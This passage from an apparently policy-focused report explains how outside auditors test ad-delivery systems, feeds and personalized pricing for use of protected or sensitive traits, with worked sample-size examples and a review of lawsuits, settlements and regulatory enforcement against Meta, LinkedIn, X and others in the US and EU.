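An auditor can open two accounts that differ in one respect, use them in the same way and compare what they receive. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues did this in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) to check whether TikTok obeys the EU's ban on ads based on profiling minors. They ran three pairs of accounts for ten days, each with a minor and an adult of the same gender, location and interests. Software sorted the 7,095 videos the accounts received into paid ads, commercial posts that creators had labeled, unlabeled commercial posts, and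 everything else. It also checked whether each ad's topic matched the account's interests.

The minors saw few paid ads, and those showed no sign of profiling. But the other commercial posts closely followed the minors' interests, with profiling five to eight times stronger than in the paid ads shown to adults. TikTok still seems to have complied, because the Digital Services Act counts something as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it. But with only three accounts and few paid ads, the test could easily have missed a small amount of profiling, so it is weak evidence of full compliance.

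For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". Some accounts then watched mental health videos for 25 extra seconds, some skipped them, and some watched every video for about seven seconds. Mental health videos made up about 45 percent of the feed for accounts that watched them longer, 11 to 13 percent for those that skipped them, and 16 to 20 percent for the rest. The search phrases had little effect on how many of these videos appeared, but they did change which kinds appeared.

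This is good evidence that watching time drives the feed, because the researchers controlled how long each video was watched. It doesn't show that TikTok infers depression, since a feed that simply supplies more of whatever people watch would behave the same way. The result therefore matters more for an effect ban than for an inference ban.

Audits of real users avoid artificial behavior, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that they are hard to scale and can't show what the same person would have seen with a different profile.

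### Matched ads

Auditors can also test a platform by buying two ads and running them at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Rival bids and the mix of people online affect both ads equally, so auditors look only at the difference in who each ad reaches. If both ads reach 60 percent men, that may be because more men were online.

Ali and colleagues developed this method in 2019 and spent over $8,500 on ads. Besides the job ads described earlier, they ran housing ads with identical targeting, and the audiences ranged from about 51 percent to over 72 percent Black. They also swapped the pictures in a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women in the two audiences had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

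A lumber job ad might reach mostly men because more men are qualified for the job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for this by comparing ads for pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but employed different shares of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98 percent of drivers were men, and Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were for software engineers and sales staff. The researchers ran each pair on three audiences. All nine tests on Facebook found a significant difference by sex in who saw the ads, while only one did on LinkedIn, and barely.

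The Facebook result is stronger evidence than the LinkedIn one. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location. In one set of tests, LinkedIn withheld the location for 31 to 44 percent of viewings. That left 300 to 500 usable viewings per ad, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 9 to 11 percentage points.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired ads for three for-profit colleges with ads for three public ones. For-profit colleges have a higher proportion of Black students, and some have poor records on debt and earnings. With plain ads that showed no faces, Meta delivered the for-profit ad to a higher proportion of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The gap grew when the researchers used the colleges' own style of ad, with pictures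 of students, rising from 7 to 11 percentage points for one pair. Meta's court-supervised system for evening out delivery did not apply, because it covers only housing, jobs and credit. In 2025, Imana and colleagues adapted the method to test that system by running the same ads with and without it.

A skewed audience for a single ad proves less. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a state agency's Google ads for people starting businesses. The agency wanted half the audience to be women, but 55 percent of the viewers whose sex Google had inferred were men. The campaign was set to maximize clicks, and men clicked more often, which may explain the skew. Without a matched ad, Corpus and Koenecke couldn't isolate the cause.

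When a platform fails a matched-ad test, its ad delivery depends on something connected to the trait. The platform may still have no field for the trait, so the test can't prove that it broke an input ban. But the test can be enough in discrimination law. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook mainly showed women ads for "typically female professions" (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, 2025). The institute accepted that outside tests by the campaign group Global Witness had established a presumption of indirect discrimination (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*). France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination that October, a ruling Meta rejects (Reuters, *Meta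 rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

### Price comparisons

To test for personalized pricing, an auditor looks up the same product from different accounts at the same time. Prices also vary with stock and random experiments, so she needs identical accounts to measure how much prices differ for reasons unrelated to the user. In 2014, Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared the results that 300 volunteers saw on 16 shopping and travel sites with those of two automated browsers that had no personal history. They counted a difference only if it was larger than the difference between the two browsers, and found personalized prices or rankings on nine sites.

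If changing one fact about an account changes the price in repeated tests, the price depends on that fact. The auditor should compare prices after coupons, because a shop can disguise a surcharge for some customers as a discount for everyone else. Even if the prices match, the shop may still personalize them for customers with years of purchase history, which new test accounts lack.

### How large must a test be?

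Suppose 12 percent of one group and 10 percent of another see an ad for costly loans. An auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large. She needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance. The two exposure rates are p₁ and p₂. If they are 12 and 10 percent, n is about 3,800.

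Now suppose she has to guess who belongs to which group, and a quarter of the people she puts in each group belong to the other. The first group's apparent rate falls to 11.5 percent and the second's rises to 10.5 percent. The apparent gap is half as large, so she needs about 15,300 people per group to detect it. An auditor who ignored the errors and tested 3,800 per group would probably clear a system that treats the groups differently.

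### Guessing race from names and addresses

Few American states record race in their voter files. In the other states, auditors and lenders often estimate a person's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial makeup of people who share the person's surname with that of the person's neighborhood.

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain neighborhood. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black are 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one, which is a probability of 67 percent. An auditor with a cutoff of 50 percent would label the resident Black, while one with a cutoff of 70 percent would leave the resident out.

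*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) checked BISG against the recorded race of 100,000 North Carolina voters. At a cutoff of 50 percent, which Meta also uses, 47 percent of the people BISG labeled Black were white, and about 14 percent of those it labeled white were Black. Errors this large would shrink the gap between 12 and 10 percent to about 0.7 points, and an auditor would need roughly 30,000 people per group to detect it. Raising the cutoff to 70 percent reduced the share of white people among those labeled Black from 47 to 38 percent, but it also excluded people whose names are weaker evidence of their race.

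They also proved that such errors can hide a real gap in a matched-ad test but can't create a false one, because they affect both ads equally. This holds only if the platform's delivery follows people's actual race and not the clues that BISG uses. Bad labels therefore don't invalidate a failed test, but they may let a platform pass when a real gap exists. In simulations with a target audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed cases where Black users got the ad at 74 to 92 percent of the fair rate.

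The researchers' correction estimates the true numbers from known error rates, and it detected the skew in those cases. But it ignores the uncertainty in the error rates, so it may make auditors overconfident. A larger sample is safer when the auditor can get one.

Platforms' own labels have gaps too. Google has no inferred sex for some users, and Corpus and Koenecke cite evidence that these users are more likely to be poor or nonbinary. An audit that leaves them out may miss some of the people most in need of protection. Buying labels may not help, since some studies have found data brokers' demographic labels less accurate than a coin flip.

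### Records and swaps

Outside tests cover only what the auditor thought to try, and companies have disclosed little about how well their own safeguards work. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to make this more transparent for large platforms' advertising systems.

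An auditor with access to a company's records can trace every input back to the form, data broker or other model that produced it. This is the best test of an input ban. If she finds customers' pregnancy due dates in a retailer's training data, the retailer has broken a ban on training with them, even if it later deleted the file. If the records show no forbidden input, the system may still infer the trait or use a proxy for it. The company may also have left inputs out of its records, so she should compare them with the data the software actually reads.

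If a system takes the trait as an input, an auditor can change its value for each person, leave everything else alone and run the system again. Any consistent change in the output proves that the trait influences it. When the trait isn't an input, she has to change cues that suggest it instead. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested employers this way in the early 2000s by sending out similar résumés under different names. Résumés with typically white names got about 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The researchers who put hints of race or age into chatbot conversations used the same method.

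Swapping a cue shows that the cue matters, but not always why. In the gambling app, moving a user's play from midnight to noon lowers the predicted response from 28.8 to 11 percent. The drop could occur because playing at midnight is a sign of compulsion or because anyone is more tempted at night. To find out, the auditor can apply the model clause's test by retraining the model with compulsion as an input and checking whether the hour's effect disappears. She can do this only if she knows who in the training data gambles compulsively.

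### When a second model can recover the trait

An auditor can also train a second model to predict the trait from the features the system uses. Gillis did this when she predicted marital status from mortgage data. In the gambling app, the hour of play alone identifies compulsive gamblers with a score of 0.85 on the same scale, where random guessing scores 0.5.

A high score proves only that the system could use the trait. The second model would also score 0.85 on an app that stored the same hours but awarded bonuses by lottery. Under a use ban, a high score is a reason to run further tests. It can't be enough by itself to prove a violation of an inference ban, because nearly every company that keeps purchase histories would then be breaking the law.

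A low score is more informative, because a system can't sort people by a trait that can't be predicted from its data. But the auditor has to try a strong model on all the features together. In the earlier experiment with tweets, a new classifier recovered traits that the first one could no longer detect.

### Comparing outcomes

An auditor who has each person's decision and trait on file can check whether groups get different results, but it is hard to choose which factors should be allowed to explain a difference. In the gambling app, 80 percent of compulsive gamblers get a bonus message, compared with 10 percent of other users. If the auditor accepts hour of play as an explanation, the gap disappears, because the app sends the message to every late player and nobody else. She will then clear the app even though it uses hour of play as a proxy for compulsive gambling.

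In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) faced the problem of which inputs to control for when they audited an online lending platform that excluded race and sex from its model. An auditor who controls for every input to such a model will find no effect of race, however unequal the loans are, but one who controls for too few may mistake real differences in risk for discrimination. Comparing default rates can also mislead. If a lender approves everyone whose risk is below 10 percent, a group with more of its approved borrowers just under that limit will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

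One study compared a lending platform's profits across groups of borrowers. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. On 79,251 loans from 2019, the annual return was 9.1 percent for women and 8.3 percent for men. It was 7.7 percent for Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So the platform seems to have charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that can't explain the results, because Black and male borrowers were among the groups with the highest target returns.

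The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. Their model also overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex would have corrected these errors, but they note that doing so would break fair lending law. The audit found a difference in results between groups even though the model used no forbidden input, so the lender could comply with an input ban and still violate an effect ban.

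This profit test suits loans because risk is a legitimate reason for charging more. It would work badly for a betting app, where high profit from addicts is the harm itself. Colorado's insurance testing has a similar limit because it accepts expected costs as a justification.

### May an auditor hold the trait data?

Most of these tests require knowing the trait for at least a sample of people. Pershan and McCrosky point out that no platform could collect data on every trait its system might pick up, and that governments or hackers may obtain whatever it does collect.

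EU law restricts the use of special category data, but the AI Act permits it for detecting and correcting bias. This permission originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring software, and only where strictly necessary. Developers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be adequate. They must also limit access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias.

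The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, extended this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them, while keeping the requirement of strict necessity. The extension matters because most feeds and ad systems are not high-risk. But it doesn't require anyone to test, and the rule against sharing the data makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor. Debt and bereavement are not special category data, so a company can study them without this permission, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

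### Why grief is harder to label than race

Auditors can find race and sex in a few states' voter files or estimate both from names, but they have no similar source for grief. A death certificate doesn't show which friends are grieving, and two people who lose a parent on the same day may recover at very different speeds.

Labels also go out of date. If an auditor surveys people in January and studies their ads in June, half of those she labeled as grieving may have recovered. That alone would halve the gap she measures and quadruple the sample she needs. Feeds change much faster. In the TikTok audit, accounts that skipped mental health videos saw far fewer of them by the second day.

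Finding enough people is also expensive. Suppose 2 percent of users are grieving, and they see an ad 12 percent of the time while everyone else sees it 10 percent of the time. If the auditor compares them with all the other users, she needs about 2,100 grieving people to detect the difference, which means surveying about 105,000 users, many of whom may not want to answer.

Auditors who use fake accounts don't need the survey, but they can only simulate grief as they imagine it. Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that their four search phrases may not capture what real users want, and that tests on new accounts provide little evidence of how TikTok treats people it has followed for years. Their software also made many mistakes in identifying harmful videos.

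A better method may be to recruit volunteers, ask them every week how they are, and record the ads they see. The auditor can then compare each person's ads before and after a loss, which rules out lasting differences between people as the cause of any change. But bereavement changes what people search for and when they are awake. If a woman looks up funeral flowers and then sees an ad for a florist, the auditor can't tell whether the system used her grief or just her search.

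## Who can enforce a ban, and has it worked?

Facebook's system for housing, job and credit ads has the longest enforcement history of any behavior-optimizing system. Private groups and the US government have both sued the company over these ads, and outside researchers have tested the remedies.

### The 2019 settlement

Landlords advertising on Facebook could once choose their audience by gender, religion and marital status. They could also exclude a neighborhood by drawing a red line around it on a map, according to *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. When ProPublica exposed an "ethnic affinity" option in October 2016, Facebook promised to fix the problem. A year later the reporters tried again, and within minutes Facebook approved rental ads that excluded Black users, Jews and Spanish speakers.

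Civil rights groups sued Facebook, which settled with them in March 2019. From 26 August, US advertisers had to declare any housing, job or credit ad. For those ads, they could no longer target people by age, gender, ZIP code or a radius of less than 15 miles, or use about 5,000 other targeting options, according to *Facebook Advertising Changes for US Clients*, a help page from the vendor AvenueHQ.

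These limits have lasted. In June 2026, Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for developers, still listed fixed ages and all genders for such ads, though credit advertisers in Europe may choose an age range. Any ad buyer can check this in the menu. The settlement had much less effect on Facebook's audience-matching tool, which kept producing skewed audiences after the company removed the tool's demographic inputs.

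### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 over how it delivered housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. That equals about 18 seconds of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion.

The more demanding part of the settlement was the Variance Reduction System, which Meta launched in January 2023 to narrow gaps by sex and estimated race in who sees housing ads. While an ad runs, the system compares its audience with the settlement's benchmark and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. Suppose an advertiser bids $2 to show an apartment ad to a viewer whose predicted response rate is 4 percent. The ad scores 0.08 and loses to a rival ad that scores 0.09. If too few women have seen the apartment ad and the system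 predicts that this viewer would help close the gap, it might raise the bid to $2.50, which lifts the score to 0.10 and wins the auction.

Imana and colleagues explain that the part of the system that makes this choice receives the latest measurement of the gap and a list of numbers that summarizes the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. Those numbers must carry some information about sex and race, or adjusting bids with them could not narrow the gap. Meta is therefore using proxies to even out results, which a strict ban on proxies would forbid.

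Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, checked compliance every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers September to December 2023, and a later report covers May to August 2024. The table gives the share of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions that stayed within each limit.

| Largest gap allowed | Target | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 |
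|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5% by sex | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10% by estimated race | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 5% by estimated race | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse could not inspect individual users' records and calculated these figures from totals Meta supplied. In late 2023, a software fault also left about a tenth of the audience samples well below their intended size, though Guidehouse concluded the fault was too small to change the result.

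Imana and colleagues tested the system with matched ads, without relying on Meta's figures. They used 36 pairs of ads, 18 of them to measure the racial gap. In all 18, the gap was above 10 percent with the system off and below 10 percent with it on. This is good evidence that the system changes who sees an ad, but weaker evidence that it meets the right benchmark, because the researchers had to estimate the benchmark from the ads that ran with the system on.

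The gap sometimes narrowed without more people in the disadvantaged group seeing the ad. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, both groups saw it less when the system was on. With the system on, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more.

The settlement allows this because it covers only the gap in impressions. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the measured gap is zero. Large and small ads also count equally towards the targets. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt 79 percent of impressions by leaving out the largest 19 percent of ads. They don't show that Meta has done this. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends counting people reached, forbidding "leveling down", and giving outside auditors enough data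 to check the results.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it has no binding targets. The researchers ran the hair-product ad on three audiences under different labels. When it was labeled a housing ad, about 43 to 44 percent of the people who saw it were Black. When it was labeled a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without the system. The test used only one ad, but it suggests that the legal targets made a difference.

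The last compliance report on the Justice Department's case page dates from late 2024. The department had announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, no court has supervised the system since then.

### The suits that followed

Private plaintiffs have since tested state law. In September 2023, a California appeals court let Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, proceed with a lawsuit alleging that Facebook didn't show her insurance ads because of her age and sex, The Verge reported. A lower court had dismissed the case.

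In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steers for-profit college ads towards Black users. That July the judge refused to dismiss any of the claims, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* presents the decision as a model for enforcing civil rights through state law, which matters more now that federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact claims. But the judge's ruling did not find that Meta discriminated.

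### Europe's ban on sensitive ad data

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Its clearest success with the ban on ads based on sensitive data took less than four months and didn't require a fine. In February 2024, four campaign groups complained that advertisers could target members of particular LinkedIn groups, which can reveal someone's politics or sexual orientation. The Commission demanded information in March, and in June LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users this way, without admitting a violation. Outsiders could see this option, as they could Facebook's menus, but they can't tell from its removal what LinkedIn's delivery model learns from group membership.

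A complaint about X has moved more slowly. In July 2025, nine organizations reported that advertisers on X had used keywords related to politics, religion and health to select or exclude users. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a faulty public ad library and obstacles to researchers' access to data. This was its first fine under the Digital Services Act. By the end of 2025, it had fined no platform for using sensitive data in ads. The fine may still help outsiders find such violations, because they need ad libraries and data access to do so.

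The European Commission has itself broken the rules on sensitive data. In September 2023 it ran ads on X promoting its proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material, and used keywords to hide them from people interested in certain politicians and parties. After the privacy group noyb complained, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions found the targeting unlawful and reprimanded the Commission in December 2024.

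### Fines and private lawsuits

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also allow fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta. A percentage cap avoids the problem of the $115,054 penalty, but a regulator still has to bring the case.

American consumer law can produce comparable sums. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion over teen addiction (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). According to EPIC, teenagers will be able to switch to a non-personalized chronological feed, and parents will be able to make it the default. Independent auditors will check compliance for five years. In *Meta settlement reaches the features, not the engine*, the Center for Digital Democracy welcomes the changes but wants companies to be required to show that their systems do not engage in prohibited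 practices against children.

New Jersey's pricing law will let shoppers sue, while Maryland and Connecticut leave enforcement to the state. Two older laws on biometric data show how much this difference can matter. Illinois passed its law in 2008 and let individuals sue, which led to many cases, including one that Facebook settled for $650 million. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce, and the state did not bring its first case until 2022. Meta settled that case for $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement.

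Private suits can also lead to disproportionate damages. The burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion under the Illinois law for scanning its workers' fingerprints, and in 2024 the legislature limited damages to one award per person. Another problem is that a shopper who pays 50 cents too much for milk has to discover that others paid less before she can sue. Class actions make small claims worth bringing, but they don't help shoppers discover that they were overcharged.

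### Deleting the model

A company that is only fined can keep software it built with forbidden data. The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete such software. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and to pay $1.5 million.

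Deleting the model suits a ban on training, because deleting only the due dates Target used would not have changed its pregnancy scores once the model was trained. An order should also cover logs of the old model's decisions, because a new model trained on them could relearn the trait. Deletion is a blunt remedy when only a few of the billions of records used to train a feed or chatbot are forbidden. The FTC obtained these orders through settlements, so they don't show how a court would rule if a company fought an order.

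The FTC has also banned particular uses of data at individual companies. Its 2023 order against BetterHelp, an online therapy service, prohibits the company from sharing customers' health data for advertising and requires it to pay $7.8 million. BetterHelp had shared such data with Facebook and others after promising to keep it private.

### The free speech challenges

Companies challenge American rules on feeds and prices mainly under the First Amendment. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards. The Court said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave.

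That gap shaped *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which a trade association challenged California's feed law. On 9 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the rule on minors' feeds. It reasoned that whether a personalized feed expresses a message depends on the facts about that feed. It did block a separate rule that would have hidden "like" counts from minors by default. The court decided only that the feed rule could take effect while the case continued, although Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings* describes the rule as upheld.

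NetChoice objects that the law will force companies to collect sensitive data from adults and children. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the same court repeated, in a case about another California law, that such broad challenges must meet a high standard. The separate suits by Meta, Google and TikTok may get further, because each company can give evidence about its own feed.

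In *National Retail Federation v. James*, retailers challenged New York's disclosure rule for personalized prices, calling the required statement misleading. New York had held off enforcing the rule but could begin once a federal judge dismissed the suit on 8 October 2025. The retailers appealed, and EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the state in February. The Washington Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) argues that the judge applied the wrong legal test and that the state had shown no public harm.

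A ban on personalized prices may be easier to defend in court than a disclosure requirement. In 2017 the Supreme Court distinguished laws about how a shop describes its prices, which regulate speech, from ordinary limits on what it may charge.

Bans on using a trait in advertising are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing without the doctors' consent. Vermont allowed other uses of the records, such as research, so the Court held that the law singled out marketers for worse treatment. A clause that forbids using a person's bereavement to sell things, but allows its use for research or warnings, makes a similar distinction. A state could answer that it is preventing exploitation, whereas Vermont was partly trying to make drug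 marketing less effective. The Court also suggested that a broader privacy law with only a few narrow exceptions would be easier to defend.

### Detection, delay and deterrence

Outsiders found most of these violations. Reporters bought ads, researchers compared audiences, and campaign groups searched ad libraries. Their methods work best when an advertiser can select a trait from a menu, or when researchers can estimate who has it. None of the ad cases against Facebook, LinkedIn or X was based on targeting people by grief, debt or loneliness.

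Facebook took almost three years after ProPublica's first article to remove the targeting options. It took longer to correct its software, launching a system against skewed delivery almost four years after researchers documented the problem. An appeal can add years. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020 that the dating app Grindr was sharing users' data with advertisers. Norway's regulator fined Grindr 65 million kroner in December 2021, and an Oslo court upheld the fine in 2024.

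The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Meta extended its delivery system to jobs and credit without a court order, but the extension had little effect in the one independent test. According to the Daily Journal, a slide shown at the 2026 teen addiction trial read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine". The witness said he did not remember writing it, and one line can't establish a company's policy. But the size of the states' settlement makes the attitude plausible. Meta is guaranteed to pay $1.2 billion a year for ten years, and each year's payment is about 0.6 percent of its 2025 revenue. The rest of the settlement depends on whether rival platforms adopt similar changes.

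Penalties that grow with the number of victims could change that calculation. In October 2026, The A.V. Club's *Meta settles multi-billion-dollar lawsuit for harming, deceiving users* reported that Meta would pay New Mexico $25 billion over its privacy promises, after a jury found 43 million violations. That is about $580 per violation, against a legal maximum of $5,000. The case shows what a state can recover when a company deceives users about their data. Such deception is easier to prove than a model's hidden use of a trait.

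The new state pricing bans have almost no track record, because only Maryland's was in force at the start of December 2026, and it had taken effect just two months earlier.
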